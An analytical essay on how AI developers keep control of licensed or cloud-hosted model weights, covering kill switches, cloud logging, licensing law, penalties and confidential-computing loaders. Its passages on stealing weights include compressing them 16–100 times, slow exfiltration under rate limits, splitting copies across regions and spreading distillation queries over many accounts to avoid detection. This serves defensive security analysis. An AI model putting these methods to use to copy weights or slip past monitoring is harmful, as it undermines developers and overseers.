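At the appeal hearing on 19 May, the Pentagon argued that neither it nor its suppliers could rely on a company that might "pull the plug" at any time because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic had no way to switch off the model in this case, but the concern is reasonable for any model that a supplier can switch off. Suppose a headquarters uses such a model to sort reports during a battle. Even if the supplier never intends to switch it off, the commander has to worry about the supplier's opinions, its finances, court orders, and an enemy who steals the supplier's password. General Lemnitzer had a similar objection to the coded locks on nuclear weapons in 1962. Even Lawfare, whose analysis found serious legal problems with the designation, accepted that Claude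 raised concerns about vendor reliability.

The developer's argument is just as strong. Without a way to stop the model, Anthropic had to rely on the government's good faith to uphold the two limits meant to restrain it. A developer can go to court instead, but that is slow. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it said it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". A developer might not find out about a secret military use of its model, and if it did, a judge asked to halt that use would probably give a similar answer.

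The nuclear locks did not raise this problem in the same form, because the President, who was elected and commanded the forces that used the weapons, could decide who held the codes. A private company has no such authority. Amodei acknowledged this when he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and Anthropic offered contract language disclaiming any operational veto. In effect, it was willing to give up the power to enforce its restrictions if they stayed in the contract, but the Pentagon would not accept even written restrictions.

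As a partial compromise, a developer could give up the power to stop a model in the middle of an operation but keep the right to end its use after a fixed notice period, perhaps using a key that expires. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude, so a military customer might accept about that much notice. However, the customer could continue whatever the developer objected to during those six months.

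## Models hosted by cloud partners

A company that uses Claude through Amazon or Google sends its requests to the cloud provider and never gets the weights. Anthropic doesn't run the service, so its control over the model depends on what the provider does for it. A large cloud provider is a better custodian than most licensees, because it has skilled security staff and would risk its business with every other developer if it mishandled one model. But the provider also decides how much the developer finds out about what happens to the model.

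### Who can read the weights

Amazon Bedrock keeps a model's weights in an account that AWS runs and the developer cannot access. Poolside, which also offers its models through Bedrock, says the account stores them in encrypted form. Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but much less against someone with access to the running service. The service must decrypt the weights when it loads the model, because a processor has to calculate with the unencrypted values. AWS's systems must therefore be able to use the key, whoever formally owns it.

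A developer could in principle keep the decryption key on its own server and release it each time the model starts. The developer could then stop the service at the next restart by withholding the key. AWS doesn't mention such an arrangement in its description of the accounts, so AWS probably handles the decryption alone.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock uses a "zero operator access" approach to data security, which implies that AWS staff cannot read the data that passes through it. The promise covers customers' data, with exceptions for misuse checks. A developer would want the same promise about its weights and a way to verify it, perhaps through remote attestation, in which a remote machine's hardware signs a report of the software it is running.

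Google's arrangement looks similar from the outside. Google Cloud offers Claude and Mistral's models through its Vertex AI service. Customers send requests to Google's addresses and have no machines to manage. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes the models as "fully managed by Google Cloud". A Google customer therefore has no more chance of copying Claude's weights than a Bedrock customer, and the people best placed to copy them work for the cloud provider.

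### Who sees how customers use the model

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 through Google and AWS, but it could learn far more about the model's use from Google. AWS's Bedrock service checks every request for Fable 5 to confirm that the customer has accepted the human review Anthropic requires. Each model has a list of data retention settings it works with, and Bedrock returns an error if the customer chooses a setting that allows less retention than the model requires. AWS runs automated checks on all the text it keeps, and its staff may read what a classifier flags, but none of the text goes to Anthropic.

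Google Cloud also logs everything for up to 30 days, for every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Automated tools search the logs, and Google employees may look at flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. According to Google's documentation in August 2026, Anthropic also required customers using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let Google share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

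In June 2026 AWS offered a similar setting on Bedrock that let it share prompts and answers with developers, and some models required it. By October AWS called the setting "legacy" and no longer supported this kind of sharing. AWS doesn't explain the change, though many customers would rather their text stayed with one company. Google may also have changed its terms since August. A developer can lose its view of how customers use its model when a partner revises its service.

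Cloud partners keep less traffic for less capable models. AWS keeps only flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models and none for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. For most of the models it sells, Google logs prompts only when its classifiers detect something suspicious, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

| | OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud (August 2026) |
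|---|---|---|---|
| Text the partner keeps | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | All traffic, up to 30 days | All traffic, up to 30 days |
| Who examines it | Automated tools | Automated tools, and AWS staff for flagged traffic | Automated tools, and Google staff for flagged traffic |
| What the developer receives | No text | No text | Prompts and answers |
| Who can suspend the customer's cloud access | AWS | AWS | Google |

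The cloud provider has some advantages as a monitor, since it knows who pays the bills and can suspend an account. The developer probably knows more about how people misuse its own model. The developer could also notice that customers of two different cloud providers were running the same scheme, if both providers sent it their records.

Ansari cites an argument by Heim and colleagues that cloud companies could help govern AI as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. He points out that these roles are harder to perform for everyday use than for training. A training customer is usually large, easy to identify and committed to a long job, whereas a deployed model gets huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs.

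Exemptions from retention create another gap. Anthropic decides which Bedrock customers may use its Claude models with no retention, so it has real influence over a service it cannot inspect. Under AWS's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, eligible customers have no retention for Fable 5 until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them supply the encryption keys and the storage for the retained text. If the key or the storage let a customer lock AWS out, the customer would control the evidence of its own misuse, though large companies have good reasons to want this arrangement. Google avoids this problem by not using customers' keys to encrypt its abuse logs.

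Commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari rated, but they depend on the operator's cooperation. AWS and Google are largely cooperative, so these mechanisms are more useful with them than on a closed military network. A partner that stopped cooperating could lie about which model it was running, and the developer would have trouble finding out.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

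AWS hosts Claude as one of many models it sells. Microsoft has a much broader claim on OpenAI's technology, under an agreement the two companies amended in late 2025 and again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" through 2032. The licence is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's new products will appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

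The amendment also ended Microsoft's payments of a share of its revenue to OpenAI. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and licensing, takes that phrase to mean that the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, a system that matches people at most tasks).

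OpenAI published the same terms, which are much clearer about who may sell the models than about who controls the weights. Neither announcement defines the intellectual property the licence covers, or explains whether Microsoft may modify a model, let outside contractors handle it, or keep copies after 2032. OpenAI no longer has to sell only through Azure, but the announcements mention no right to withhold a model that it thinks Microsoft is not ready to protect.

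Such a right would matter because the next version is usually a developer's strongest leverage, as it was for Anthropic with the Pentagon. If Microsoft's licence covers every model OpenAI releases until 2032, as the wording suggests, OpenAI has given up much of that leverage. OpenAI still has some protection because Microsoft is a major shareholder, and a leak would reduce the value of its investment. This gives Microsoft a reason to guard the weights well against thieves and rogue employees, but it would not settle a dispute between the companies over what Microsoft may do with them.

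The freedom to use any cloud makes OpenAI less dependent on any one partner, but it also creates a security risk. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute, according to Directions on Microsoft. If each new host receives its own copy of the weights, every deal adds machines to secure and employees to trust, and a thief needs to breach only the least secure host.

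### Security levels and second approvals

A developer can write security requirements into the agreement before it hands over a model. "Reasonable security" is hard to test, so RAND's five security levels, one for each grade of attacker, offer a more precise standard. A system at level 1 should probably stop amateurs, level 3 should probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

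A developer could require level 3 from each partner and have an outside assessor check it. The requirement has to cover every copy, because a thief who can choose where to attack will pick the least protected one. If the developer holds a model at level 4 and a partner holds it at level 2, the model has only level 2 protection against that thief. The partner also provides this protection itself, so its management could turn it off if they wanted to misuse the weights.

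Two-person access addresses the rogue employee more directly. No one can read the weights, or change the settings that protect them, until a second authorised person approves. Suppose one engineer in a thousand would steal a model. If two engineers' intentions were independent, the chance that both would take part would be one in a million. The real risk of theft is higher, because colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit and a manager could order both of them to cooperate.

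At the West German air base in 1962, the two-person rule had come to mean that a German guard watched an American custodian. A developer could use the same rule to its own advantage by requiring one of its employees to give the second approval. This employee would need to see only the request to open the weights and the reason for it, not customers' prompts. The partner's management could then no longer copy the weights with only its own staff's approvals. However, the partner would still run the computer that enforces the rule, and it would object to waiting for another company's employee when a service failed at night.

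The rule would also have to cover the software that loads the model, which routinely reads the entire weights file without anyone asking for permission. An engineer who could change that software without a second approval could make it send a copy of the weights elsewhere.

### Slowing the file down

Since frontier models are large, a partner can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. The time a thief needs is:

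time = file size in bits ÷ (compression factor × speed in bits per second)

Copying a 1-terabyte model at 1 megabit per second takes about 93 days, so a security team would have that long to notice the theft. A thief can shorten this time by compressing the file first.

| Compression | Size of the file | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time at a tenth of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.5 years |
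| 4 times | 250 gigabytes | 23 days | 7.6 months |
| 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 100 times | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | 9 days |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports that an attacker could shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss. Ordinary compression has to leave the model quick to load and run, but a thief only has to unpack the weights once, so can accept a slow process that takes a lot of compute. At 100 times compression, a transfer that would have taken three months would take less than a day.

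The last column shows the effect of slow theft. A thief who uses a tenth of the permitted speed needs ten times as long but is harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic. Without compression, the theft takes two and a half years, which makes it hardly worth doing because the model would be badly out of date by then. With 16 times compression, the theft takes two months.

A limit of 1 megabit per second is also tight for a service with many users. One token of English text is about four bytes, so the link could carry roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A busy service might need 100 megabits per second. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would still extract them at 1 megabit per second, and the times in the table would apply.

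Keeping copies in several places, such as Bedrock's regional accounts, weakens the limit further. If ten regions each held the file behind a link of 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth from each. The thief would then have the whole file, uncompressed, in nine days without exceeding the limit in any region.

A developer should therefore ask for a cap on total unexplained data across regions, as well as a limit on speed. A 50-gigabyte cap would stop a theft of weights compressed 16 times, however slow the theft was. If the weights were compressed 100 times, the cap would have to be under 10 gigabytes. These limits would not stop someone from carrying out a drive, and the partner could raise them without the developer knowing unless the developer had its own record of the traffic.

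### OpenAI's attempt to withdraw from Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX in 2026 shows why developers may choose not to switch off a hosted model at once, even though they often say they can. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose between several companies' models. It resold access to OpenAI's models and, as far as is known, never held their weights. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026.

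Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI did so, but proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days away, the longest notice the contract allowed.

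OpenAI planned to leave its existing models running until then but to withhold new ones, including its upcoming flagship, Astra. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), programmers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor after the shutoff for chat and some other tasks, though not for autocomplete or background agents. They could also have installed OpenAI's own coding extension. OpenAI would have dealt with these users directly and could have suspended one of them without cutting off the rest.

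A developer's threat to withdraw its models has less force when a rival is willing to take the traffic. Cursor had some protection against losing a supplier. Michael Truell, one of its founders, wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). Anthropic said it would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

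OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal strengthened protections for its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two teams had made it possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

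OpenAI's threat may have worked, since SpaceX wanted Astra and OpenAI supplied it only after SpaceX had accepted stricter terms. Commercial pressure could explain the outcome equally well. TechCrunch, as relayed by Clubic, guessed that OpenAI did not want to give up a popular coding tool while trying to increase revenue before its stock market listing. Without the text of the new protections, there is no good way to choose between the two explanations.

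In both readings, OpenAI was technically able to stop serving Cursor in August but continued through the whole notice period and beyond. Its contract, its concern for programmers who relied on the models and perhaps its own revenue gave it reasons to delay. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June because the government had ordered it to restrict them. When the developer itself decides to withdraw a model, the process may take months or turn into a negotiation.

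### Copying the capability without the file

OpenAI was worried mainly that SpaceX would distill its models, meaning train other models on their outputs, rather than steal their weights. Musk had admitted during cross-examination that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI had earlier accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of the same practice. Distillation can happen even if a cloud partner guards the weights perfectly.

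To distil a model, a company sends it a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers to the same prompts. The company still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it, and it learns only what the answers reveal. But it avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

Collecting a model's answers can cost little. Suppose a company wants 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, those 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000, while developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars to create a closed model. A link limited to 1 megabit per second would carry the answers, about 40 gigabytes of text, in under four days. The limit could not block them without also blocking the product that customers pay for.

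Counting each customer's requests would not reveal much either. If the company spread the work over 10,000 accounts and 100 days, each account would send only ten requests a day. Ansari lists this tactic, in which one user poses as many, among the threats a monitoring system must handle. To find such a campaign, somebody would have to notice what the accounts had in common, such as a payment method, the hours they were active or prompts built from the same template.

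Developers and cloud providers each hold only some of the logs, which makes that search harder. A company could open some of its accounts with AWS, some with Google and some with the developer. AWS would see only the traffic on its own accounts and would not pass the text to the developer. For models with no retention, there would be no stored text to search. The filters that decide which traffic AWS keeps for OpenAI's models may not help, because a request to fix a piece of code looks harmless whether the answer goes into a product or a training set.

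A reseller such as Cursor might not need fake accounts. Its customers write real prompts and its software displays the answers, so its owner could in principle collect both. OpenAI would see only normal traffic from a large customer. Cursor has offered customers arrangements under which it does not keep their data, which would prevent this as long as its owner honoured them.

Musk's admission is unusually strong evidence that a closed model was distilled, because it came from the head of the company that did it. But it emerged from a lawsuit that Musk had brought against OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company, and a developer cannot count on learning about distillation that way. The December agreement is supposed to restrict what SpaceX does with OpenAI's outputs as well as its models, but Clubic notes that nobody outside the companies knows what would prevent another dispute.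 If the new restrictions are only contractual, OpenAI is relying on the same kind of promise that xAI had already broken.

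## Whether licence terms are followed and can be enforced

What a business does with weights on its own machines is normally private. Researchers measuring compliance have therefore studied openly published models, because anyone can read their licences and search public code for programs that use them.

### Terms that drop out along the way

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the licence details of 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets on Hugging Face. They selected 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub for Python programs that named one of them. Some programs only mention a model in a comment, so they analysed the structure of the code and kept only programs with commands that run a model. This left about 136,000 software projects using 6,999 models. They ran a licence scanner on each project and checked whether its licence was compatible with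 the model's.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5 percent had conflicting licences. In 85 percent of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one, which lets people do almost anything with the project. Machine-learning licences often ban certain uses and require anyone who builds on the model to pass the bans on. Only 0.4 percent of projects kept the terms of a machine-learning licence, and 6.7 percent kept a ban on commercial use.

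The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on one reading of these licences. When Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were designed for ordinary software, only 3.2 percent were in conflict. Most of the difference comes from the researchers' own rule that a project must include the model's licence terms even if its code has a different licence. But a programmer who publishes fifty lines of code that fetch a model from Hugging Face may not have given anyone the model. Users would download it from the original page, with the original licence beside it, so a court might see no breach. The researchers, however, expect that a more cautious lawyer would find more violations than they did.

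By their estimate, 86 percent of the conflicts would disappear if projects chose different licences, which suggests carelessness more than bad intent. The method cannot detect misuse such as fraud, because the presence or absence of required notices doesn't show what a project is used for. It also cannot detect private software or a separate deal between a company and a model's developer, and a wrong licence label on Hugging Face would produce a wrong result.

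*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, found a similar drift from restrictive to permissive licences. Google's Gemma licence is an example of a restrictive one, since it requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. The study suggests that pressure to be open influences developers more than fear of being sued.

Neither study covers a company, such as a bank, that has signed a contract for weights and has lawyers to read it. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, advises checking the licence before deploying an open-weight model and tracing the licensing history of any model that someone else has modified. Companies that pay for such advice probably comply more often than hobbyists. The studies are better evidence of what happens after the first recipient passes a model on,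 when the licence terms often get lost.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's terms for Llama prohibit military use and espionage. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper about a military chatbot they had built on a Llama model. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the chatbot, ChatBIT, was meant to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. The researchers hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command.

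Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The Chinese defence ministry and the researchers' institutions did not respond. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that the project had achieved much, since the researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records. Their paper did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

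This is good evidence that military researchers ignored the ban, because they described the work themselves. But Meta seems to have had no other way of finding out about it. Pomfret and Pang also describe a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company who used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics. These cases don't show much about how useful Llama was to the Chinese army, which would be less likely to publish more important projects.

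It is also unclear which terms applied. Pomfret and Pang say ChatBIT used Llama 2 but date that model's release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. If the researchers used the original, they may have downloaded the leaked copy without agreeing to Meta's terms.

### Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026, Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer called Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed it. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5". VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model. If Cursor had blocked it again or renamed the model, Fynn's test would not have revealed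 the link to Kimi.

Kimi K2.5's licence allows commercial use, but an unusual condition, quoted by a user on Hacker News, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at about $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month, about eight times the revenue threshold.

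Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi. One of its founders, Aman Sanger, said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake, and another executive said that Kimi accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2. Moonshot said it was proud to have provided the foundation, and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Cursor therefore had permission to use the model, but this doesn't settle whether it should have displayed Kimi's name. VentureBeat concluded that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first.

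The answer depends partly on whether the agreement with Fireworks replaced the public licence, which the companies' reported statements do not settle. It also depends on what the licence means by "derivative works". Most people would call Composer 2 a derivative because it started from Kimi's own weights. Duan (2025) raised the same problem about an earlier Kimi licence in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, with the harder example of a company that uses Kimi only to clean the training data for a separate model. Duan also asked how anyone would count monthly users when that licence allows a company to sublicense the model.

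Moonshot had little reason to enforce its licence terms against Cursor, a customer that brought it good publicity. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, was also based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A developer with a stronger grievance would have to decide which legal right to rely on.

### Copyright

Copyright would be the most useful right, because its owner can sue anyone who copies the work, including people who never signed a contract. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights in the United States. American copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights work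 much like a procedure for turning an input into an output.

A reasonable objection is that courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that people can't read, and that someone who takes a model usually copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any other form.

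A developer might instead claim copyright in its collection of training data and argue that the weights contain it. Henderson and Lemley think few developers would try, because authors and publishers suing AI companies make much the same argument, and the companies deny it. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but a licensee can replace that software with another program.

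If copyright does not protect model weights, some related laws also offer developers little help. The main American law against breaking digital locks covers only locks on copyrighted works, so a customer who broke the encryption on a model's weights might not violate it. The federal hacking law would cover an outside thief who broke into a licensee's servers, but probably not a licensee that misused weights it was entitled to open. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not break that law just by using it for a forbidden purpose.

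Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use. Meta sent takedown requests over the leaked LLaMA weights but eventually gave up, as copies spread and some recipients challenged the requests.

### Contract

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a bank's employee posts a model online, the developer can sue the bank for breaking its promise to keep the model secret, but it has no such claim against a stranger who downloads the file, because the stranger never made that promise.

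Even against the bank, the developer may have to argue that federal copyright law does not override its contract. Contracts are governed by state law, and federal law overrides any state law that creates a right equivalent to copyright, a doctrine called preemption. American courts disagree about how far this doctrine applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence term banning commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties while copyright affects everyone. Many courts have followed it.

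Other courts have rejected claims based on terms of service. The lyrics website Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 a different appeals court ruled that it was really trying to enforce a copyright it did not have. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, rejected similar claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected public posts. He wrote that allowing the claims would let X create "its own private copyright system".

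Henderson and Lemley apply this reasoning to AI. They think bans on training a competing model are the most likely to fail, because they restrict copying of material the developer does not own. Bans on harmful use are more likely to be enforced, since a rule against impersonating people, for example, protects something other than the right to copy. Developers may also hesitate to sue, because many trained their models on text collected from websites whose terms forbade it. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce such terms strictly, it could lose more in lawsuits over its own training data than it gained.

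They think it is mostly good that these terms are weak, because the terms can discourage safety research and shield large companies from competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, but admit that developers would have fewer ways to stop misuse in the meantime. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of terms they cannot enforce.

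This case is much stronger against terms that millions of users accept with a click than against a contract for weights. Alsup said he was not dealing with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", a phrase that fairly describes a deal between a developer and a bank. Promises to pay also tend to survive preemption. A developer that negotiates with each licensee and charges for the model therefore has a better legal position than Meta has with Llama, but only against the licensee.

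### Trade secrets

Under US trade secret law, a person who has signed nothing can still be liable if they acquire a secret while knowing, or having good reason to know, that someone stole it or broke a promise to protect it. This would cover a rival that privately bought a leaked model from a bank employee.

The owner of a trade secret has to show that the information is valuable because others do not have it, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. For weights, such measures might include confidentiality agreements with every licensee, a short list of people with access, encryption and records of each copy. A developer that sent the file to customers with few precautions would have a weaker claim. In the miqu case, for example, a defendant could cite Mensch's statement that the model had been distributed "quite openly".

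Secrecy is also easy to lose. Once thousands of people have downloaded a file from a public site, a court is unlikely to treat it as secret, although the person who leaked it can still be liable. Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, working out how a product functions by studying it. Distillation from answers a customer obtained lawfully might count as reverse engineering, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that a standard-form contract could forbid it.

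A developer thus has most legal protection while a leak is still private, which is when it is least likely to know about it.

### Clauses and the evidence for them

Contract clauses can improve a developer's chances of finding out whether a licensee is following the terms. The table lists seven kinds of clause and the evidence a developer would need to use each one.

| Clause | What the licensee agrees to | Evidence the developer would need |
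|---|---|---|
| Audit | Let an inspector in | Access records and equipment lists from before the notice of the audit |
| Logging | Record who opens the weights file, and when | Logs stored where the licensee's managers cannot edit them |
| Notice of breach | Report a suspected leak within a fixed time | Emails or incident reports that date the first suspicion |
| Deletion on termination | Destroy every copy when the contract ends | A signed certificate and a list of every machine and backup that held a copy |
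| Change of ownership | Report a new owner and let the developer cancel | Company filings, or the licensee's own disclosure |
| Agreed damages | Pay a fixed sum for each breach | Proof of the breach, but not of the exact loss |
| Escrow | Let a neutral third party hold a key or a copy | The third party's record of each release |

The wording of a licence affects how much a developer has to prove. Mistral's customers must report that someone *may* have accessed the weights, so Mistral would have to prove that a customer had grounds to suspect a theft and didn't report it, not that the theft happened.

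A promise to delete the weights is the hardest to check. Cohere's right to audit lasts for a year after the contract ends, so the company could at least look for the model on the servers that used to run it. Requiring a named executive to sign a certificate of deletion adds some pressure, because someone who would ignore a deletion clause may be less willing to sign a false statement that could later support a fraud claim.

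OpenAI had no trouble using its change-of-ownership clause against Cursor because SpaceX's purchase was in the news. A developer might never learn that an investor had quietly gained control of a smaller licensee unless the contract required the licensee to report it.

In escrow, a neutral third party holds something and releases it under agreed conditions. Software customers have long used it to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. With encrypted weights, the third party could hold a spare decryption key and release it if the developer failed or cut the customer off in breach of the contract. This would partly address the customer's fear of a sudden shutdown, but the developer would no longer be the only one able to unlock the model.

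If the model appears somewhere it should not, the developer must prove that the file is its own and that it came from a particular licensee. The developer can usually prove the first easily by comparing the weights with its original. The second is harder to prove unless each licensee's copy carries its own fingerprint.

### What a breach would have to cost

Suppose a breach is worth $10 million to a licensee, and the developer detects such breaches one time in five. Suppose also that the licensee keeps the $10 million even if it is caught. If the penalty is *F*, its expected cost is one-fifth of *F*, so the breach is unprofitable only if:

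*F* ÷ 5 > $10 million, or *F* > $50 million

If the licensee has to give up the gain when caught, the extra penalty only needs to exceed $40 million, because the repayment covers the other $10 million.

The calculation assumes that the developer wins a claim for every breach it detects. If it won half of those claims, a licensee that broke the terms would pay one time in ten, and the penalty would have to exceed $100 million. A licensee with $5 million in assets could not pay either sum. The example also leaves out losing access to future models and damage to the licensee's reputation, which could deter a bank more than the penalty would.

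A developer might try to write the $50 million into the contract as agreed damages, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far above any reasonable estimate of the developer's loss. The sum needed to deter a breach depends instead on the licensee's gain. If a licensee leaked the weights to a competitor, the developer could plausibly lose $50 million in sales. But if the licensee secretly ran extra copies for its own staff and saved $10 million in fees, the developer would have lost about $10 million, and a court might strike down a payment five times as large.

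Better detection avoids this problem. If the developer caught half of all breaches, the penalty would need to exceed only $20 million. If it caught nine in ten, a little over $11 million would be enough, and a court would have much less reason to refuse a penalty so close to the unpaid fees.

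## Running encrypted weights on a licensee's hardware

A contract can make a breach expensive, but a licensee with a readable copy of the weights can still commit one. To prevent copying, a developer could deliver the weights encrypted and arrange for the licensee's machine to use them without letting anyone there read them. This is difficult because the machine normally has to decrypt the weights to use them.

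Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, avoids this problem but is far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system called THOR that runs a language model this way on graphics chips and produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take more than 40 minutes. Developers have therefore turned to trusted execution environments, which decrypt the weights in a part of the processor that the machine's owner can't access.

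### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for this. (Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.) The design assumes that an attacker may control everything on the machine outside the protected environment, and one of its intended uses is a model on a customer's own premises. Simplified a little, it has five steps:

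1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the licensee, who can store it anywhere. The developer keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. So far it has to trust only the encryption and its own staff.
2. The licensee's machine starts a trusted execution environment and puts a small program inside it, the loader, which will decrypt and run the model. The developer has to trust whoever wrote and compiled the loader, including the authors of any outside code in it.
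3. The hardware computes a hash of the loader and signs a report that contains it. This is remote attestation. The report also includes a temporary public key, which anyone can use to lock a message that only this environment can open. The developer now has to trust the chip maker, because the signature means nothing if the chip measures the software wrongly or someone has obtained its secret signing key.
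4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved loader. If both are correct, it locks the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The developer has to trust everyone who can change the key server's rules.
5. The loader decrypts the weights and runs the model, usually with the help of graphics chips. The developer has to trust the makers of all these chips to keep the licensee's administrators out, and the loader not to send the weights anywhere.

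The developer doesn't have to trust the licensee at any step, provided the hardware works as promised.

The licensee has concerns too, because its prompts pass through the loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the loader's source code. Whoever compiles it could still add hidden code, so each party should compile the same source separately and check that the results are identical. A hospital could then verify that the loader doesn't send patient records to the developer, instead of relying on a promise in a contract. The loader can't contain any secrets, because the licensee can take it apart.

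The location of the key server affects who can decrypt the weights and whether the developer can cut off access. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option, but the company could use it to decrypt the weights. A server belonging to the developer avoids this, but it is difficult to build well and the licensee's machine must be able to reach it. The third option is to run the key server inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves the protected hardware. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. On a licensee's premises, however, this would put the key and the model in the same building, and the developer could no longer end the licence simply by refusing to send the key.

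The developer must also remove a loader version from its approved list if it discovers a flaw in it, or a licensee could deliberately run that version and still receive the key. The encrypted file is worth protecting too, since someone could keep a copy for years and wait for the key to leak.

This was still early work in June 2025, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) says it was too soon to forecast what designs or features might come of it. The post also suggests that the loader could run the model only on requests signed by a safety classifier, which would be particularly useful for licensing. If the classifier ran inside the protected environment, the customer could not remove it, and it would work without a connection to the developer. But like a trained refusal, it could miss a forbidden project split into many small requests.

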